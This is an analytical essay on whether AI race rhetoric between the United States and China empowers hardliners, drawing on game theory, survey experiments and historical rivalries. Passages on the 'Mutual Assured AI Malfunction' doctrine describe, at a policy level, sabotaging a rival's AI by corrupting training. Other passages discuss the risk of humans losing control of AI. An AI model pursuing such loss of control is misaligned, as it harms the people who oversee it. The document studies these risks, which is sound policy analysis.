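It is harder to tell whether the Chinese who cite Americans are hardliners. American hawks and doves argue in public, so anyone can see which of them use China as an argument. In China, the army's writers and *Global Times* fit the description, but the foreign ministry used the same American essay to call for cooperation. Amodei is also hard to classify. He asked his own government to show restraint in building AI and to be firm towards China, and *Global Times* presented the first request as a disguise for the second.

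## Whether AI race rhetoric strengthens hardliners on the other side

### The China argument against regulation

Americans who cite China's progress in AI are often trying to win a domestic argument about regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk oversight could remove, so a country should win the race before regulating AI. This argument meets the third step of the four-step test, in which hardliners gain power by citing a threat, only if it changes what the government does.

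When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies made similar points in submissions to the White House that March. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and said that state rules could undermine national security. Anthropic asked for the removal of barriers to rapid AI deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly.

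A politician can warn about China and still favor regulating AI. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, launched a plan for American AI safeguards in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for the technology.

The argument has had mixed success. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters said that without it the country would lose the race to China. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and in September California passed a safety law for the largest developers.

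Even the successes are weak evidence that China made the difference. An industry has reason to oppose new rules with or without a foreign rival, and many Republicans dislike regulation in general. Stronger evidence would be someone who changed sides because of China, as McKenna did because of Germany in 1909. Google comes closest. In 2018 it pledged not to use AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge while two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition. But this was a public explanation, and Google could also earn money from military contracts.

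Abiri objects that sacrificing safeguards for speed is worthwhile only if it produces a lasting lead. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity as China, yet Chinese models nearly caught up. Hawks can use this to argue that China is more dangerous, without mentioning that it also suggests any lead the United States gains by dropping its safeguards will soon disappear.

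### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies opposed the argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Two weeks later Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote.

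Dario Amodei then called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their most advanced models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

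Trump answered the September call with the China argument, but David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour. That objection doesn't depend on China. Because opponents can argue against the plan without mentioning China, it is harder to tell how much power the China argument gives them.

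Hawks can influence a moderate proposal without defeating it. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By 2026 he wanted his own industry to slow down, but with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Kennedy had made a similar bargain to get the test ban through the Senate. But Amodei already supported chip restrictions, so they were not simply a concession to hawks.

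Other developments in the debate are evidence against a loop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in endorsing the September call. If fear of China had controlled the industry's politics, its leading executives would have been unlikely to support a slowdown. But they risked little by endorsing one that would bind every company, because none of them had to slow down alone.

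### What hardliners can gain in Beijing

Chinese hardliners can gain posts, budgets and control over policy, though they cannot win a national election. Soviet hardliners sought the same things, and historians can follow their disputes because the archives later opened. Beijing's internal debates remain closed to scholars, who, as Abiri notes, have to infer what officials want from public statements and changes between drafts of a rule.

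China's rules for generative AI are one such case. A 2023 draft would have required companies to get a licence in advance. The final version, published that July, dropped the blanket licence and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. Reuters judged it "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the government kept its security assessments and its requirement that output reflect "core socialist values", because it was unwilling to give up political control to speed up AI development.

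This looks like a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but the clearest winners were companies and officials who wanted economic growth, who were not necessarily hardliners towards the United States. Abiri quotes Chinese leaders on the importance of AI, but quotes nobody who used an American threat to argue for the weaker rules.

Spending provides somewhat better evidence. China's government has set up three large investment funds for its chip industry, worth about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The largest came after the American restrictions of October 2022, which gave supporters of self-reliance a strong argument. However, the first fund came before both those restrictions and the main American measures against Chinese technology companies, so the restrictions may have increased the spending but did not start it.

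Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, may have changed Chinese policy in the summer of 2025. He was defending a decision to let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China. He told CNBC that the Chinese were not getting America's best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that the aim was to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

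Lutnick was explaining an American concession to sceptics at home, but his remarks made it harder for the Chinese to accept. Senator Jackson had done the same to a Soviet concession in 1974. Lutnick's remarks strengthened the case of Chinese officials who wanted to stop relying on American chips. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei's chips and had raised security concerns about Nvidia's, so it might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

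Less is known about the army. An American lead in military AI gives it an obvious argument for a larger budget, but does not make officers' positions secure. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the military command. Xi has also accepted at least one limit on military AI, agreeing with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

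Chinese advocates of AI safety face a problem similar to Amodei's. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for global cooperation but insisted that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, which Abiri reads as an implicit warning against restrictive rules. A Chinese official who supports international safety standards has to show colleagues that they are not another way to hold China back, and American promises to stay ahead make that harder.

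In the fourth step, the tougher policy must become a new threat to the country that provoked it. This happened quickly in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already listed. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, with special scrutiny for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. The next day Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Each government justified its move by pointing to the other's. But on 30 October Xi and Trump met in South Korea and suspended the measures for a year. The exchange was mainly about trade, and the governments were reacting to restrictions rather than speeches. It also shows that leaders who control their own hardliners can stop such an exchange within weeks.

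### Experiments with Chinese and American citizens

Several survey experiments have tested parts of this process. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States. As the spiral model assumes, people in both countries tended not to recognise how their own country's defensive actions look from the other side, and this tendency was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

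The experiments also tested empathy, which many scholars had recommended as a remedy. Considering the other country's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation, because empathy can backfire when people see the other side as a threat to their identity and goals. An American who learns that Chinese officials see chip restrictions as an attempt to keep their country down may conclude that China will fight back, and so prefer tighter restrictions. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries and finds instead that taking the other side's perspective reduces support for escalation. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers, warns of the risks of relying on perspective-taking.

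Prompting people to consider things that theorists expect to reduce fear did not easily lower their sense of threat either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They tested four such prompts: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. The distinction between offence and defence would be even less useful for AI, because the same model can serve either purpose.

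Other experiments deal more directly with the third step. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports two survey experiments in China and a study of public opinion around real US naval patrols in the South China Sea. When people regarded a foreign act as a provocation, they disapproved more of their government if it failed to respond firmly, rather than simply rallying behind it. A Chinese hawk can therefore use an American provocation to pressure the leadership, although the study measured public disapproval, not whether any hawk gained a post or a budget.

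American restrictions also affect views on technology. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which US protectionism reduced support for trade, and parallel experiments found the same effect on support for technology cooperation. The reaction was partly a wish to retaliate against the United States, but people also became less favourable to trade in general. If the same is true of AI, American restrictions could also weaken Chinese support for working with countries other than the United States.

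A Chinese leader can respond with tough words without losing much public support, as long as the words are vague. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) gave Chinese citizens scenarios about territorial disputes, some hypothetical and some that reminded them of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that it did not carry out. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) also found substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments, with people worried about damage to China's international reputation. Complaints about "technological hegemony" are closer to bluster than to an explicit threat, so they commit Beijing to very little. American hawks who quote them as evidence of Chinese plans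 may be reading too much into them.

These experiments concerned trade barriers, naval patrols, territorial disputes and general fears about the rival. They did not test whether Chinese people become more hawkish when they hear an American say that the United States must win the AI race, or whether similar Chinese statements affect Americans this way. A speech about AI may frighten people much less than a naval patrol. The Chinese public also has little direct influence on the country's AI policy, although people closer to power are not obviously less hawkish. Weiss found in five surveys that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that elites and internet users were even more hawkish.

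### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

Some Americans want the United States to outbuild China and also threaten to sabotage its most dangerous AI projects, while accepting that China could do the same to American ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the Americans who had done most to spread the idea of an AI race with China. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through superintelligence could begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training of the rival's models, launch cyberattacks on its power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

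Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would deter both sides. If each government expects its rival to ruin any attempt at dominance, neither can win by rushing, and hawks lose their best argument for speed. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they warn that without such a deterrent, officials who find defeat unacceptable might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of their own AI.

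Deterrence requires a threat that would work and that the other side believes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI project meets either condition. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over computing that appears harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

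*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a state might consider such an attack rational. If superintelligence could let one state disarm all the others, a rival would have to strike before the project was finished. It might choose a limited cyber or conventional attack and hope the other side would not respond with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves.

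Those conditions suggest that a government threatened with sabotage might hide its project or try to finish it before anyone attacked. The threat is supposed to restrain hardliners, but it could strengthen them by giving them a reason to demand secrecy, guarded sites and more speed. Moderates who wanted to publish safety research or invite foreign inspectors would find it harder to make their case, since openness would help a saboteur find the target.

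Experiments give some support to this concern. *Coercion and Provocation*, by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, reports strong evidence from survey experiments that coercion can make its targets more determined, and weaker evidence that the reasons are honour, vengeance and reputation. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) asked Chinese citizens in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested five ways for China's leader to make a concession. Four of them, including accepting United Nations mediation and pointing to the harm conflict would do to China's development, raised approval above the level for an unexplained concession. The fifth, backing down in the face of American military threats, lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. A Chinese leader who stopped an AI project because of an open American threat could expect a similar reaction.

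The nearest real cases are attacks on nuclear programmes, and their results have varied. Iran stepped up its enrichment after the Natanz explosion of 2021. Iraq responded to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 with a larger, secret weapons programme. But Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. All three countries were much weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. China has them, so an American president would have more reason to hesitate to attack, and Chinese leaders would have more reason to expect this.

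Supporters of the proposal treat AI projects as what the conflict game calls strategic substitutes, meaning that toughness on one side makes the other back down. Critics expect them to be strategic complements, meaning that toughness on one side makes the other tougher. A government might back down after a secret warning that it could obey without embarrassment, but a public doctrine is more likely to make it tougher, because its hardliners can quote the doctrine.

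### Two arguments against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* begins by accepting the hawks' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, the technology would have to improve suddenly and be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing very dangerous for three reasons. A rival would have good reason to attack. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. And whoever controlled the system would have too much power for American democracy to restrain.

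Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, such as Rousseau's stag hunt, each side prefers that neither race and will race only if it expects the other to, so a speech can start a race by changing what one side expects of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both governments would race even if nobody made a speech about it.

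The conflict game shows how this could happen. With the original numbers, in which *m* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.8, a government whose cost of acting hawkishly is 0.4 holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below one in three. If foreign speeches raise its estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, it races too. The strong version of race rhetoric, in which second place means permanent subjection, can also raise *d*, the loss from being dovish towards a hawk. If *d* rises to 1, the threshold for racing falls from one in three to one in four.

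*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, relies less on the assumption that governments are perfectly informed. The three risks are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of the technology. The paper suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a war to prevent it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

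If Rendall and colleagues are right about what officials believe, race rhetoric could do harm by persuading them. Chinese leaders would learn from American speeches about total dominance why they should fear coming second. *The Manhattan Trap* cites as an example a 2024 essay in which Amodei wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, but they do not show that this has begun.

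The two papers also disagree about how easily governments could check an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a state's superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, so inspectors could recognise one. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, hardliners will always be able to say the rival is cheating.

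### How AI differs from the earlier conflicts

Arms makers have profited from rivalries since at least 1909, but AI companies have more ways to do so. They build the technology, advise the government on the rival's progress, and would have to obey any new rules. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had special access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. The companies' influence strengthens the loop between hardliners in arguments about speed and regulation, but weakens it in arguments about trade, because Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China. American hawks who want to cut China off therefore face opposition from some of the country's richest companies.

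Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Governments can count ships and missiles, although the British Admiralty still overestimated the German fleet in 1909. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A hawk who exaggerates a rival's progress may never have to admit the mistake, and a moderate government cannot easily prove that it has held back. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated conflict, a mistake that only one side can see can trap two peaceful groups in hostility. The difficulty of observing AI progress strengthens the loop, and secrecy would make it worse. The effect is currently smaller than it might be because many Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and test.

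The loop between American and Chinese hardliners is weaker because the AI race has not led either country to kill anyone or remove the other's moderate leaders. In Elster's Israeli study and in Iran, attacks helped hardliners more than threats did. But without violence, moderates also have one less argument. Pezeshkian's supporters could point to the harm the war was doing to Iran, whereas Americans and Chinese who want to slow AI development are mostly warning about harm that has not yet happened.

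The most important difference is that AI itself may endanger both countries. Moderates can argue for restraint without asking anyone to trust the rival, since a country that loses control of its own AI suffers even if its rival is peaceful. In the conflict game, this raises the penalty for acting hawkishly. If the penalty in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the government races only if it sees at least a two-in-three chance that its rival is racing, up from one in three.

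That works only if a country's own restraint makes it safer. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway may think that holding back would barely reduce the risk of an accident and would add the risk of defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the danger as a reason to race, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. A common danger can help moderates or hardliners, depending on whether people believe the other side would also slow down.

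## What weakens the loop, and who can make peace

Hardliners have eased some of the best-known rivalries. A simple hardliner feedback loop doesn't allow for this, because each threat brings more hardliners to power and they make more threats. Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist, went to China in 1972. Menachem Begin, whom *Time* called a "superhawk" when he became Israel's prime minister in 1977, returned the Sinai to Egypt. Ronald Reagan had dismissed détente as a "one-way street", but in 1987 he signed a treaty with Moscow that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Atal Bihari Vajpayee took the bus to Lahore nine months after testing nuclear weapons. Each of these hawks held power but then did not take the tougher line that the fourth step of the loop requires.

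### Why voters trust a hawk's offer

Leaders know more about a rival than voters do, because they see secret intelligence and can question experts. When a dove proposes a deal, voters can't tell whether the rival is ready for one or the dove would have proposed it anyway. A hawk is reluctant to make deals, so a hawk's proposal is better evidence that the rival is ready. In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien calls this the standard explanation of Nixon's success.

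An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of all moments are right for a deal. A dove offers talks at all of the right moments and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, while a hawk offers them at 40 per cent of the right moments and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The chance that the moment is right is then 56 per cent (1 ÷ 1.8) after a dove's offer and 89 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.45) after a hawk's.

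The political scientist Kenneth Schultz added party competition in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). In his model, voters are unsure whether the rival would return cooperation or exploit it. They know which party is more hawkish, but not exactly how hawkish its leader is. A hawkish party's leader who offers cooperation looks more moderate than voters had feared, which appeals to centrist voters. A dovish party's leader who makes the same offer looks soft, and may have to be tough to seem moderate. Lyndon Johnson's fears about Vietnam fit this pattern.

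On this logic, doves are more eager to start cooperation, but it is more likely to last if a hawk starts it. When a hawkish party makes an agreement, the opposition is more dovish and has little reason to cancel the agreement if it takes power. But voters' trust in hawks could also help an aggressor, because voters who assume that a hawk would never be fooled may not look closely at what the rival has promised.

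### How Americans judged hawks and doves

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments. They describe the main one in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban. Will it hurt him at home?* (2020). In spring 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president facing a dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. The president was randomly described as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that policy had not changed.

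Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, they punished both presidents, but the dove much more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost some. When the policy came from a hawk, people were more confident that it served the national interest and more likely to see the president as a moderate.

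These results explain why a hawk can make peace while losing less support than a dove would, but they also give hawks a reason not to try. Even the hawk lost support by making the offer and gained only if China cooperated, so a hawk who doubts the rival would do better to leave things as they are. Using election surveys and an experiment, Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, found that voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, which helps hawks at the polls even after allowing for whether voters agree with their policies. A hawk who makes peace may therefore be risking a valuable reputation.

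The imaginary president also had no opponents or hostile newspapers. The editors of an article by Mattes and Weeks (2018) noted that Schultz himself, with Sarah Kreps and Elizabeth Saunders, doubted that Donald Trump could count on a hawk's advantage in his 2018 talks with North Korea. The foreign leader's reputation matters too. In a 2019 follow-up with 1,455 respondents, Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the other country's leader was a hawk, because they did not trust that country to keep its side of the bargain. Two hawks may therefore struggle to make peace with each other, even if each could persuade the public at home that peace was wise.

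### Leaders who face elections and leaders who do not

Most rivalries include at least one leader whom voters cannot remove. Goldfien argues that a dove is the better peacemaker in an autocracy. An autocrat has little need to persuade the public, so the outcome depends more on how much the autocrat wants peace. Foreign governments should therefore prefer to deal with a hawk in a democracy, who can get an agreement accepted. Mao Zedong, for example, told Nixon that he "preferred rightists". In an autocracy, they should prefer a dove, who will keep making offers.

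Goldfien compares two successful pairings of this kind, Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Begin with Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. The rivalries differed in most other ways. Egypt and Israel were neighbours fighting over territory, and the war of 1973 had made them more equal. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart, with no major territorial dispute, and Soviet power was declining.

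Americans' approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, but their approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he did the same. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

Gorbachev removed the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and promoted officials who wanted better relations, with little concern for public reaction. By the time he visited Washington in December 1987, 60 per cent of Americans considered him different from earlier Soviet leaders. This weakened the second step of the loop, because American hawks could no longer quote the Soviet leader so convincingly as evidence of a threat.

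Sadat also ignored opposition at home, continuing the peace process as several foreign ministers and senior aides resigned. According to Henry Kissinger, he believed that it would take a strong Israeli leader, rather than an affable one, to make peace. Begin's reputation helped to persuade Israelis that giving up the Sinai was necessary, and 75 per cent of them supported the 1978 Camp David accords just before parliament voted.

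Two successes don't show how often such pairings fail, or whether other pairings work equally well. Goldfien recommends studying all rivalries to find out. Calling Sadat a dove is also debatable, because he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Goldfien bases the label on what Sadat said and offered early in his presidency, but a hawk could reply that Israel made peace only after Egypt had shown it could fight.

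Autocratic doves are also less secure than the theory might suggest. Goldfien argues that senior officials in an autocracy are well informed about foreign affairs, so hawks have no special ability to persuade them that peace is wise. But these officials may have budgets and careers to protect, and can remove a dove who threatens them. Malenkov and Khrushchev both lost power to their colleagues. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. Goldfien concludes that peace with Russia or China may require a fairly hawkish Western leader, but that the rise of a dove in Moscow or Beijing could matter just as much.

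### What happens when the rival does not respond

A leader who offers cooperation depends on the rival to return it. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) used event-history methods to track leaders in international rivalries between 1950 and 1990 and estimate their risk of losing office. He defined doves as leaders who offered cooperation that the rival did not return, and compared them with leaders who took a harder line.

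Colaresi found strong evidence that the doves were more likely to lose power, and concluded that rivalries give leaders a domestic incentive to keep the conflict going. This is some of the broadest evidence for the third step in rivalries between states, although the rival's hardliners can bring that step about just by blocking a reply, without threatening anybody. When Kennedy asked for eight inspections after Khrushchev had offered three, he unintentionally embarrassed Khrushchev.

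The comparison is not an experiment, so a rival might have ignored an offer because the leader who made it already looked likely to fall. Colaresi's data could also understate the danger. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait until they are well ahead in the polls before trying diplomacy, in which case the leaders who took the risk were safer than average to begin with.

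A rival's tone also affects these incentives. *A Preference for War*, a survey experiment by Gottfried and Trager, found that aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader increased the approval an American president could expect from going to war and reduced the value of a compromise. Respondents also judged compromises by whether they divided the disputed goods fairly. Milder language could therefore weaken the third step by making war less rewarding for the other side's leader. But an aggressor can speak mildly without giving anything up, so words alone are poor evidence of peaceful aims.

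### Kydd's costly gestures

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a peaceful state can prove its intentions by taking a risk that an aggressive state would refuse. The peaceful state might cut the forces it would need for an attack, or pass up an easy chance to expand. Either kind of state loses if a rival exploits its restraint, but an aggressive state also gives up a conquest it wanted.

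Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose at once whether to cooperate or compete. Each knows whether they themselves are peaceful or aggressive, but only the odds for the other player. These are the payoffs in the second round:

| | Both cooperate | You compete, other cooperates | Both compete | You cooperate, other competes |
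|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful player | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
| Aggressive player | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

A peaceful player should cooperate in the second round only if there is at least an even chance that the other will too. If only one player in three is peaceful, two peaceful players who know nothing more about each other will compete. In the first round, each has a chance to find out whether the other is peaceful. The payoffs in that round are those of the second, multiplied by a number that makes the stakes smaller or larger.

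Suppose that peaceful players cooperate in the first round and then trust only those who did the same. The next table gives the average total over both rounds when one player in three is peaceful.

| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Peaceful player cooperates first | Peaceful player competes first | Aggressive player cooperates first | Aggressive player competes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
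| One-fifth | $0.62 | $0.42 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Equal | $0.89 | $0.78 | $0.78 | $0.89 |
| Three times | $1.56 | $1.67 | $1.22 | $2.00 |

When the first round is worth little, aggressive players cooperate too, because they give up little for the chance to gain more by cheating later. When the first round is worth three times as much as the second, even peaceful players will not risk cooperating. The two types behave differently only when the first round's value is between these levels, and cooperation then reveals who is peaceful.

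Kydd claims that suitable stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other at first. If the other player is peaceful with probability *t*, and *t* is below one-half, then with these payoffs the first round must be worth between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*) times as much as the second. That range runs from two-thirds to 2 when *t* is one-third, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 when *t* is one-tenth. A real government cannot measure trust or stakes exactly, so it could easily miss such a narrow range.

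Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. A cooperative first move was also better evidence that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

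The theory was much less accurate about how often peace would result. Averaged over all levels of trust, the highest rate of second-round cooperation between peaceful players was just over 40 per cent. Even when two-thirds of players were peaceful, the highest rate was only 54 per cent. When one-third were peaceful, peaceful pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes. Many players were so suspicious that they acted against their own interests. In one high-trust version, a peaceful player could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from competing, but many still competed. Experienced diplomats might do better than students, though they also have more to lose.

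If a gesture that requires sacrifice works, it replaces the threat in the first step and leaves the rival's hardliners with less to cite in the second. Offensive realists, scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other, object that an aggressor will cooperate while the stakes are small and strike when they are large. In the low-stakes results, more than two in five friendly moves came from aggressive players, which supports this objection. Larger stakes reduce the deception but make each mistake more harmful.

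A concession can also change the balance of power in the next round. Kydd's basic game treats the rounds as separate contests, but losing the Sudetenland's fortifications made the rest of Czechoslovakia easier to conquer. Yoder and Haynes note that later models have extended Kydd's result to cases where power shifts between the two sides. A government still has to choose concessions that won't help an aggressor win the next confrontation.

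### Osgood's small announced steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical plan he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession, explains that it is part of a wider effort to reduce tension, and invites the rival to respond in a way of its own choosing. It then makes the concession on schedule, in a way the rival can check, even if the rival hasn't agreed to anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger.

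Osgood meant the series to continue for a while even if the rival did not reciprocate. Hardliners can easily dismiss a single friendly act as a trick or a sign of weakness, but they have more trouble explaining away a long series of kept promises. The plan therefore works mainly on the second step, by weakening the hardliners' claim that the rival never gives anything up. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere resembled such an initiative, and the limited test ban followed within weeks.

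An aggressor could accept each concession and give nothing back. Osgood's answer was to keep the early steps small, retain the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and resist firmly if the rival used a concession to encroach. That limits what an aggressor can gain, but Kydd's model suggests that small steps are a weak test of intentions, because an aggressor can return them without giving up much. Colaresi's findings also suggest that a leader who keeps making unreturned concessions may lose office before the rival has had time to be convinced.

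### Private and public offers

A secret offer might avoid that penalty, since voters cannot punish a failure they never hear about. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov examine when such an offer would be believed. In their model, a normal group sends a costly private message only after it thinks it has seen a hostile act. Bad groups, which always choose conflict, send the same message just often enough that the receiver is undecided about whether to trust it.

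In this model, a message that didn't reduce the sender's payoff would be useless, because every sender would like the other side to be peaceful, including one who plans to attack. A message that reduces the payoff only slightly can even be dangerous when it comes from a normal group. Suppose peace is worth 1, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.5, and being peaceful when the rival attacks is worth -1. Suppose too that, after the alarming act, the sender sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival is bad. If the message reduces the sender's payoff by less than 0.2, the sender still attacks afterwards. If the reduction is between 0.2 and 0.6, the sender keeps the peace. If it is above 0.6, no normal group sends the message.

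Private messages can prevent a conflict but not shorten one that has started, because two normal groups that are fighting stop only when one mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 5 per cent of the time, the average conflict lasts 20 rounds, with or without messages.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where people are likely to build on a first success and private channels where they are not, because a leaked success can lock in peace and a leaked failure can lock in distrust. Their advice rests on a result about equilibria rather than on historical evidence, but Senator Jackson's boasting about the Soviet concession on emigration in 1974 illustrates the danger of publicity.

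Secrecy mainly protects against the second and third steps, because hardliners cannot campaign against an offer they don't know about. It also helps an aggressor, since a government negotiating in secret has fewer critics to warn it that the other side is lying. And a private message cannot change a hostile public's mind. Sadat sent an envoy to meet Israel's foreign minister secretly in Morocco in September 1977, but it was his public visit to Jerusalem two months later that made ordinary Israelis enthusiastic about his peace initiative.
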